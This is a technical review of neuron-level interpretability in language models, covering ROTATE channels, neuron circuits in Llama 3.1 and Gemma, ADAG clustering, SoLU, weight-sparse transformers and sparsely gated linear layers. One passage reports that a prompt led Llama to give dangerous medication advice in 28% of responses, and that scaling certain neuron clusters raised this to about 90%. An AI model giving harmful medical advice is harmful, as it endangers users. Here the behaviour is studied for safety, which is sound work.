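Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has positive activations on technical text about negation and polarity, such as comparison operators in C code, and negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The gate row has one channel for "negative" and another for "until", so either topic opens the gate. The up branch then separates the topics by sign. Its value was 1.76 in an example about polarity and −2.25 in one about time, which gave activations of 2.76 and −4.53. The neuron is polysemantic, but the sign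 of its activation distinguishes the two topics. This supports Shabalin and Piotrowski's decision to treat each gated neuron as two possible features.

### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. The decomposition needs no data, but describing the channels does, because a language model wrote each short description from the channel's top tokens and the texts that best matched the channel.

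In the faithfulness test, another prompt produced 40 texts that fitted a description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. In the completeness test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and five descriptions, four from other neurons, and had to pick the neuron's own. The comparison method used features from existing SAEs with directions similar to the neuron's weights. The table shows the better of two versions.

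| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Faithfulness, SAE features | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness, SAE features | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Completeness, random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

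ROTATE outperformed the SAE features everywhere, but those SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split up a neuron's weights. The absolute scores are more informative. In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the faithfulness test. The test is also fairly lenient, since random descriptions passed 17% to 25% of the time, whereas a test at the usual 5% level should rarely pass an unrelated description. This may be because texts on almost any specific topic activate neurons more than the neutral texts did.

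In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the original weight vector, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that a direct projection misses. But we would also expect a median rank near the middle if the tokens were unrelated to the neuron. Different random starting points led to very similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9, but a search can be stable and still find directions that the model doesn't use.

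Ablation provides the best answer to this worry. Avrahamy and colleagues matched each strongly activating text to the gate channel closest to its residual stream vector. Removing that channel from the gate row brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. The matching favours a large effect for the chosen channel, but it doesn't guarantee that the others will have so little effect. On the output side, they gave the model the down column to decode and found that removing a channel from it cut how often the model produced that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%. This shows that the channels separate the content of the weight vector, but it doesn't show how removing one affects the model's ordinary predictions.

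Channels also improve automatic neuron descriptions, particularly for moderately strong activations. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, descriptions built from channels won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest existing method, which relies on top activations. Avrahamy and colleagues wrote separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Doing so would separate the two topics of neuron 9005 but still combine the two kinds of positive activation in neuron 31.9634.

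### What a vocabulary-based method can miss

ROTATE looks only for directions that correspond to tokens, so Avrahamy and colleagues note that it will miss neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence. They also chose their four layers for how well they align with the vocabulary, then picked neurons at random within those layers. In other layers the scores were above chance but often lower, and completeness fell to 36% in layer 8 of Llama.

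Oh and colleagues' findings suggest that this could be a serious restriction, at least on the output side. In their ungated 405-million-parameter models, only one neuron in twelve noticeably changed the scores for the next token, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten of all neurons mainly affected the inputs to neurons in later layers. Vocabulary channels can still describe such a neuron if it writes in directions that resemble tokens, but the tokens then label an intermediate signal rather than a prediction.

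ROTATE also analyzes each neuron separately, so it can split a polysemantic neuron into parts but can't join related parts of different neurons. If ten neurons share one feature, ROTATE can at best find a similar channel in each. A feature that emerges only from their sum may not appear in any of them, and finding it requires following the computation across neurons.

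## Tracing circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1

A feature that emerges only from several neurons together is easier to find by starting from a behaviour and working backwards to the neurons that produce it. The result is a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Most researchers who trace circuits in language models have built them from features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because they believed neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons would work as well. Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, are the strongest evidence for neurons as units of analysis in a gated model.

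### The case for sparse autoencoders

Much of that belief goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. In blind ratings, the learned features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But that model had no gates, and the ratings measured whether a person can understand a unit, not how many units a circuit needs. A behaviour may depend on only a few neurons even if nobody can describe what they do.

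Later work on circuits compared SAE features with "neurons", but Arora and colleagues point out that these "neurons" were usually coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down projection has mixed the hidden units. Circuit studies had rarely used the hidden units themselves as a baseline.

SAEs also have drawbacks. Besides leaving an error term, they can split one feature into several narrower ones, and a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one does. Following a model through training also requires training new SAEs along the way. If neurons gave equally small circuits, researchers could avoid these problems.

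### Scoring a circuit

The nodes of a circuit are units such as neurons or SAE features, and its edges record how strongly one node influences another. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

To score a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average activation over a dataset, run the model, and measure what remains of the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, the measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, such as "are" minus "is" after "The parents". Two quantities follow:

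faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the preference for "are" is 4 points in the full model and 1 point when every node is ablated. If it is 3.7 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. If it is 1.3 with only the circuit ablated, the completeness is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because the nodes outside it can't perform the task on their own.

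The agreement benchmark has four sentence templates. The simplest contains only a subject, and the others put a phrase or a relative clause near it, as in "The athlete that the managers", where the verb has to agree with "managers". Each example has a partner in which the relevant noun changes number. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the nodes and 40 new pairs to evaluate them. To choose the nodes, they estimated each one's contribution, called its attribution score, and kept the k highest-scoring nodes, for many values of k.

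The SAEs came from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues used the smaller SAEs, which have about 32,000 features each. They let a circuit include an SAE's error term as a node if its attribution was high enough, which helps the SAEs.

### Measuring before the down projection

The first change was to use the neurons' activations as nodes instead of the MLP's output coordinates. This made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores.

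The layer's structure explains the difference. Each MLP layer in this model has 14,336 neurons and writes a vector with 4,096 coordinates. Each neuron adds a multiple of its down column to that vector, and the column generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 places. Preserving one neuron's contribution in the output therefore means keeping nearly every coordinate, and each coordinate also contains contributions from the other 14,335 neurons. Arora and colleagues say the difference arises because the neuron basis is privileged and the output basis is not. Their attribution scores are consistent with this explanation. A few neurons had very large scores, while the scores for output coordinates were closer together. The high-scoring neurons were also spread through the model's depth, while the high-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

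With this change alone, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

### Splitting the credit between two branches

The second change was to the attribution method. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. The method averages the gradient, the rate at which m changes with that activation, over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. Ten steps require ten backward passes through the model, and the estimate can be noisy in deep networks.

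They replaced it with RelP (relevance patching), which needs one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time and named it in *RelP*. RelP runs the model normally on an input, then computes gradients while holding fixed the sigmoid factor in SiLU, the attention weights and the scale factors in the normalisation layers.

A gated neuron still multiplies two varying numbers after this. Write g for the input to SiLU, u for the up branch and s for the fixed value of sigmoid(g), so that the activation is h = s·g·u. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives

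g·(s·u) + u·(s·g) = 2h

The two branches together receive twice the available credit. Each gated layer on a path would double the credit again, so a path through ten of them would receive 1,024 times too much. RelP's "half rule" halves the gradient at the multiplication, so each branch gets h/2. If g = 2 and u = 3, the activation h is 5.28 and each branch gets 2.64.

This equal split is a convention. If two paired sentences differ only in the gate branch, the gate causes the whole change in h but gets only half the credit. The credits add up exactly only when activations are measured from zero. Such errors can misrank neurons, but they can't inflate a circuit's score, because Arora and colleagues scored every circuit by ablating nodes in the original model. A poor ranking would only make circuits look larger than they need to be.

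With RelP, about 200 nodes gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons matched the SAEs. A six-token prompt has about 2.75 million combinations of neuron and position, so 200 nodes are less than 0.01% of the total. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those on the residual stream.

RelP's advantage over other methods varies. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching, which swaps in a component's activation from another input and measures the real effect. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for a simpler gradient method. On SAE circuits in a 70-million-parameter model, they found that RelP performed comparably to integrated gradients and took less compute. Arora and colleagues also ran a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and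 MLP layers, where RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as the best simple gradient method's.

### What the agreement result does and doesn't establish

Agreement is an easy case. The prompts are nearly identical except for whether one noun is singular or plural, so a circuit has to carry very little information. The held-out sentences also follow the same templates as the training sentences.

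Setting nodes to their average also leaves much of the model's computation intact. Neurons that detect that a verb should come next are active in every prompt, so their average is close to their usual activation and ablating them changes little. The 200 nodes are therefore those that carry the difference between singular and plural. When Arora and colleagues set nodes to zero instead, in a version of the test without paired sentences, neurons still gave the smallest circuits. Attention kept running in all the neuron circuits, so the score measures only what the MLPs contribute.

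The experiment compares the neurons with SAEs that decompose the MLP's output, the attention output or the residual stream. None of these SAEs decomposes the MLP's hidden activations, as those in *Towards Monosemanticity* did, so we can't tell from the experiment whether another set of directions in the same hidden space would do better than the neurons. The experiment also doesn't include a random rotation of the hidden activations, which would most directly test whether these particular axes are responsible for the small circuits. The comparison with MLP outputs is only a rough substitute, since it changes the number of dimensions as well as the axes.

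A circuit diagram with few nodes can still have too many edges for anyone to read. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges, out of at most 500,000, to get faithfulness above 80%.

The result extends to Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which also have gated MLPs. Neuron circuits in these models were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues describe the neurons as "competitive" with SAEs, a slightly weaker result than in Llama, where neurons matched SAEs. Larger SAEs made little difference to circuit size in the 2B model.

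### Plus and minus neurons

Arora and colleagues label a neuron with its layer, number and a sign, such as L19/N12056−. Each sign has its own description because a gated neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on different kinds of text.

The descriptions come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to describe neurons from text that activates them, and released descriptions for every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they kept the best of 20 candidate descriptions, judged by how well a second model could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on such automated measures.

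They are less good at revealing what a neuron does in a circuit. L19/N12056 was among the most important neurons at the subject noun in one of the agreement tasks. Arora and colleagues read through its strongest examples and found that it goes negative on plural subjects in English, while its positive activations seem to occur, less cleanly, on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of the negative side mentions "direct references to objects or concepts", with nothing about plurals in the part that the paper prints. (The agreement circuits also come from the base model and the descriptions from the chat model, so using them together assumes that fine-tuning left the neurons' roles alone.)

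The same neuron shows why a sparse circuit is weak evidence that each neuron has one meaning. Its positive and negative activations both relate to plurals, which makes it useful for agreement, but they occur in different languages and on different parts of speech. Other neurons in the circuit are more mixed. L30/N11158, which had the highest attribution at the last noun before the verb, activates positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. To be included in the circuit, a neuron only has to differ reliably between "The parent" and "The parents", and its activations on other text don't affect its score.

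### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the second main experiment, the chat model receives 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from the city to the state and from the state to its capital. Researchers at Anthropic had already used learned features to trace this behaviour in one of their own models, and found separate groups of features for the two steps.

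Arora and colleagues traced back from the sum of the model's five highest token scores and kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas prompt. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups found at Anthropic.

| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
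| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All four mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The group names describe the neurons' roles in this one prompt. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, and one neuron in the "Say Austin" group apparently responds to a piece of spelling.

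To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that made sense. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. This is much better evidence than the descriptions alone, although the researchers chose the constant separately for each group, and some of the values are far outside the neurons' normal range.

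Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of one neuron, L23/N8079−, by factors from 0 to 2 across all 50 questions. The neuron's description is the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. For most of the questions, scaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in its hidden layers. The neuron can't do that mapping by itself, because it always adds a multiple of the same down column and so can't write "Austin" for one question and "Sacramento" for another. It probably makes capitals in general more likely than states, and other neurons supply the right one. That is still a clear, consistent role for a single gated neuron, at least on questions about capitals, which are the only ones the experiment covers.

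### Twelve neurons left out

Before interpreting these circuits, Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They argue that neurons which are always active "do not seem to provide useful task-specific information".

This is a reasonable way to simplify a diagram, but the neurons were not minor. Seven of them, none of which has a description, reappear in another experiment in the paper, where the model has to guess a user's gender from a remark about their habits. Each accounted for about 3% to 14% of the output. These shares can't be added up, because early neurons act partly through later ones and so their shares overlap. When the answer was "non-binary", five of the six largest contributions listed came from these seven neurons.

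Their contributions also varied with the answer. For one of them, L7/N6673, almost every "non-binary" example had a lower attribution score than the other examples. The neuron may do the same thing every time, with its share shrinking when other neurons contribute more. Either way, leaving these neurons out makes the remaining circuit look more interpretable than the full one.

### Neurons for the last digit

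Arora and colleagues also traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons whose attribution separated sums ending in a particular digit from all other sums, and found at least one that did this well for each of the ten digits. The best, L21/N10677−, separated sums ending in 1 with an AUC of 0.999.

To check for false positives, they repeated the search with remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost nothing except for 2 and 5, which divide 10. For 3, 7 and 9, scores stayed close to chance. So the last-digit neurons aren't just a result of searching through many neurons.

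The automatic descriptions mostly miss this role. The one for L21/N10677− is about the word "and" before lists. The description for L28/N10436−, which tracks sums ending in 7, is closer because it mentions years such as 2017 and 1797. The same neuron's positive side has a weaker link to sums ending in 6, so its two signs also do different things.

These scores differ from a probe's because a probe compares a neuron's activations, while attribution multiplies the activation by the neuron's effect on the tokens the model is about to produce. A neuron could be active on every sum and still score well if it affects the output only when the answer ends in a certain digit. The experiment therefore shows that single neurons *affect* the output selectively, which is arguably more relevant to a circuit, but it doesn't show that they *respond* selectively.

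In a further test with antonyms in nine languages, Arora and colleagues found neurons for particular languages, for words such as "hot" and for dimensions such as temperature, but none for the general relation "opposite".

### Does gating help?

Arora and colleagues suggest that the move to gated layers "may have enabled packing more features without sacrificing sparsity", and that designers may have been selecting for sparse MLPs without intending to. They add that mixture-of-experts layers make computation even sparser.

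The paper doesn't test this, because all its models are gated and it has no ungated model for comparison. In Smithline and Mascioli's toy networks, gating made the average neuron *less* specialised. Both findings can be true, since a task may depend on few neurons even if each of them mixes several signals. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives better evidence that a design can make circuits readable, but the design it tests forces most weights to zero, which gating does not do.

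### Circuits without hand-picked neurons

The 23 neurons in the Dallas circuit are 9% of those found by tracing, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an informal write-up of about 20 hours of experiments on Gemma 2 2B, raises this objection and the question of whether less readable neurons can have just as much influence. Most of the model's neurons looked uninterpretable and were active on 10% to 25% of tokens. When neurons were ranked by their change in activation between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient, the high-ranking ones had sharper peaks and were often easier to interpret.

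Copying the activations of the top 100 neurons from one prompt to another moved the model's preference between two answers by 11.06 points, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. A large gap is expected because the ranking selects neurons for this effect. In one case, changing a single neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. The results, described in the post as exploratory, cover only a few kinds of prompt, but they suggest that Llama is not the only model in which a few neurons have a large influence.

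*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the circuits paper, automates the step that relied on hand-picking. For each neuron in a circuit, it computes two profiles: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It clusters neurons if both profiles are similar. Language models then describe each cluster, and other models score the descriptions by using them to predict the profiles.

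Looking at inputs this way reveals dependencies that a list of top examples can hide. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight tokens before a neuron's peak were enough to explain its activation only in the first three layers.

On the capitals questions, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 clusters. The unmodified model answered "Austin" to the Dallas question with a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect alone. On another question, the model gave "Georgia" a higher probability than the correct answer, "Atlanta", until Arora and colleagues switched off a cluster labelled "state name bias".

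So the main steps of the circuit still appear when nobody chooses the neurons. But the groups are less distinct than one would expect from their labels. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer members of a cluster are to each other than to the nearest other cluster, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The labels are also inconsistent. The paper describes one cluster as suppressing "factual city answers" in one list and "Phoenix Arizona" in another.

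Arora and colleagues also compared the automatic descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups of neurons from the original Dallas circuit. The model and the expert were about equally good at describing what activates a group, with average correlations of 0.774 for the model and 0.779 for the expert. The model was better at describing what a group does to the output, scoring 0.812 against the expert's 0.648. However, the model had an advantage because it made 20 attempts at each description and kept the best-scoring one.

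ADAG's most practical test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. The user in the prompt complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry. Without intervention, 28% of responses were harmful. Zeroing a cluster of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling a cluster of 23 neurons that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The interventions also did some general damage, raising the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21% and 13%, respectively. Still, both clusters seem to matter in the unmodified model, since the first contributed more on versions of the prompt that the model tended to refuse, and the second contributed more on versions that elicited harmful advice.

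## Layers designed to make their units readable

Nobody designed Llama's layers to be easy to interpret, but researchers who train their own models can choose an architecture or training method that makes features more likely to line up with neurons. Bilinear layers are also designed for interpretability, but they make the weights easier to analyse, whether or not individual neurons are readable. Three other designs change the units themselves. Such a design can look more successful than it is, because it may make the units that researchers inspect easier to interpret while moving the complicated part of the computation elsewhere.

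### Softmax linear units

GELU is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x), so it scales each neuron's input by a factor that depends only on that input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each entry of x by its softmax value, which is the exponential of that entry divided by the sum of the exponentials of all entries. These factors add up to 1, so a larger factor for one neuron leaves less for the others in the layer. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which almost removes the two smaller entries.

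This competition penalises features that use several neurons at once. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, a feature could raise one neuron to 4 or four neurons to 2. The two input vectors have the same length, but SoLU shrinks the second much more.

| | One neuron at 4 | Four neurons at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Length after GELU | 4.00 | 3.91 |
| Length after SoLU | 3.55 | 0.88 |
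| Length after SoLU and layer normalisation | 2.83 | 2.83 |

GELU preserves a feature whether it is on one neuron or spread across four, while SoLU leaves the four-neuron version with a quarter of the strength of the single-neuron version. SoLU therefore encourages training to put important features on single neurons. The original definition of a privileged basis requires this kind of encouragement, which doesn't follow from an activation function being elementwise.

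Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier for people to interpret. The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, didn't know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 pieces of text that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% with the ordinary activation function to about 60% with SoLU.

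In the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Since raters saw 60 neurons from each version, the difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters can't recognise in two minutes.

The gain was most noticeable in early layers, where the same researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which responded to the English word.

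### What the extra normalisation let through

SoLU on its own made models worse at predicting text. They performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. One would expect this if ordinary models rely on superposition and SoLU prevents some of it.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. The models then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. All the ratings above come from models with this normalisation. Normalisation alone also seems to help interpretability, because a 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the model with both.

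However, the normalisation also undoes much of the penalty on features that use several neurons. It subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so a weak pattern comes out as strong as any other. In the table, the two versions of the feature have equal lengths again after normalisation.

The penalty still applies when both kinds of feature are active at once. If one neuron is at 4 and four others are at 2, SoLU makes the single-neuron signal about seven times as strong as the four-neuron signal, and normalisation can't reverse this because it rescales all the neurons together. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two tiers of features: those on single neurons, which dominate whenever they are present, and the rest, which pass through weakly and regain their strength afterwards.

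The raters saw activations from before the normalisation, where features of the second kind are small and easy to miss. One researcher compared activations before and after normalisation for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and the researcher wasn't blinded, but the result agrees with the calculation.

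Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their ratings too. A neuron's strongest activations show whether it has a single meaning when strongly active, but it may also respond weakly to many other things. That is a particular problem for SoLU, which favours neurons that respond strongly to one thing.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and limited the models' connections by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. The MLPs used GELU and had no gates.

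With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. This discourages the model from spreading a concept across many channels. The sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which the architecture of an ordinary transformer does not. A neuron that reads one channel needs only one nonzero input weight, but to read the same information after a random rotation of the stream, it would need nearly all its input weights to be nonzero.

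Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do it when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. They counted each nonzero weight between two units in the circuit as an edge. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

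The averages came from general training data rather than the task's own prompts, so a circuit also has to include units that are active in every prompt. Llama's agreement circuits could leave those units out.

Their circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the parts of the attention head have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. By comparison, Arora and colleagues found that Llama's agreement circuits had few neurons but a very large number of edges.

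A circuit for closing nested lists passed a harder test. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the explanation isn't specific to sparse models.

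Even this circuit was more complex than its diagram. Its six channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits 59 other units that had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are still spread over several polysemantic units, particularly in harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They also chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity.

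### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't speed them up much. If the total number of weights stays the same, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but makes its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

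They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside "bridges", maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The same kind of edit to a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. This is a promising way around the inefficiency of sparse models, but two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model don't show that the sparse model explains the dense one in general.

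### Can pruning make a circuit look too simple?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories and measured circuits by their number of nodes. This is a useful check because counting edges favours sparse models almost by definition. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, but only some of them did on the third.

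Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model was unlikely to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a circuit for something the full model doesn't do, although it needs more nodes.

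Some units also changed roles after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned model, with the opposite sign. In another task, each prompt had two names, and the correct pronoun had to match the first. The two names always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could also get the right answer by using the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many pruned circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those cases right.

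Layer normalisation was partly responsible here, as it was with SoLU. Removing most of a model's units leaves a weaker signal in the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales it back up. A few units can then do what took many units in the full model. When Drori held the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

These results are about the pruning method and don't show that sparse training fails. Drori also replaced pruned activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Using zero gives smaller circuits, but they may be less faithful. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing their circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. That shows the units matter, but not that they do the same thing in the full model as in the pruned one.

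In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule, as a Python function, for when the weight matters. They tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. They counted a rule as good only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

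| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The two Drori models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The difference between them is good evidence that sparse training changes the model itself, not only the circuits that pruning finds. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Some may follow rules that the method can't express, since most of the functions only checked for particular tokens. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does.

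Looking at a neuron's weights can be worthwhile even when the neuron seems easy to interpret. In the model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits, a detail missing from a label such as "detects numbers".

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

SoLU and weight sparsity both try to keep neurons from sharing work. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, instead gave each layer a huge number of neurons and used very few of them for any one token. The design, called sgatlin, is a mixture-of-experts layer in which each expert is a single neuron with no activation function. It computes

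sgatlin(z) = Σᵢ gᵢ·(wᵢ·z)·dᵢ

where z is the vector from the residual stream, wᵢ is a neuron's input row, dᵢ is its output column and gᵢ is its gating weight. A separate gating network scores the neurons and keeps the eight with the highest scores. The layer does this in 16 parallel channels and adds the results, so each token uses 128 neurons. By Schug's scaling formula, a layer of the 1.2-billion-parameter model has about 92,000.

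A layer of linear neurons would normally fail the rotation test, because the next matrix could undo any rotation. Selecting only some of the neurons prevents this. Suppose one neuron reads x and another reads y, they write to separate outputs, and both have gating weights of 1. At x = 4 and y = 1, keeping both neurons gives (4, 1), and two neurons rotated by 45 degrees can produce the same output. Keeping only the first neuron gives (4, 0), but keeping only one of the rotated neurons gives (2.5, 2.5) or (1.5, −1.5), so neither rotated neuron can replace the first.

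The neuron axes are special because the gate keeps or drops whole neurons, much as ReLU does. This is true only if the gate acts differently on different neurons. If two neurons were always active together, with gating weights in a fixed ratio, one could mix them without changing what the layer computes.

Schug calls the neurons linear, which is accurate for given gating weights. But these weights are the gating network's scores, which are also linear functions of z, so a selected neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, as a bilinear neuron does. The mixing of signals that Smithline and Mascioli found in gated layers could in principle occur here too.

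### Performance without an activation function

Schug compared sgatlin with ordinary, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers at four compute budgets, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Replacing standard feed-forward layers with sgatlin improved perplexity across the budgets. Adding an activation function to sgatlin's neurons made perplexity worse. At the largest budget, it rose from 18.19 to between 20.64 and 21.09 with ReLU, GELU or Swish. One likely reason is that these functions nearly switch off selected neurons with negative inputs, wasting some of the few neurons each token gets.

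Of the three designs, only sgatlin seems to improve performance. But the comparison matched the number of arithmetic operations rather than training time, and current chips handle scattered neurons less efficiently than dense layers. The compute budgets were also small, so the advantage may not hold in larger models.

There is much less evidence on interpretability. Schug trained a four-layer sgatlin model on simple children's stories and compared the sets of neurons that the gate selected for different tokens. In the second layer, names formed a group near pronouns, and punctuation marks and forms of "to be" formed separate groups. For "dog" in one sentence, the most similar selections included those for other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no obvious connection to the word.

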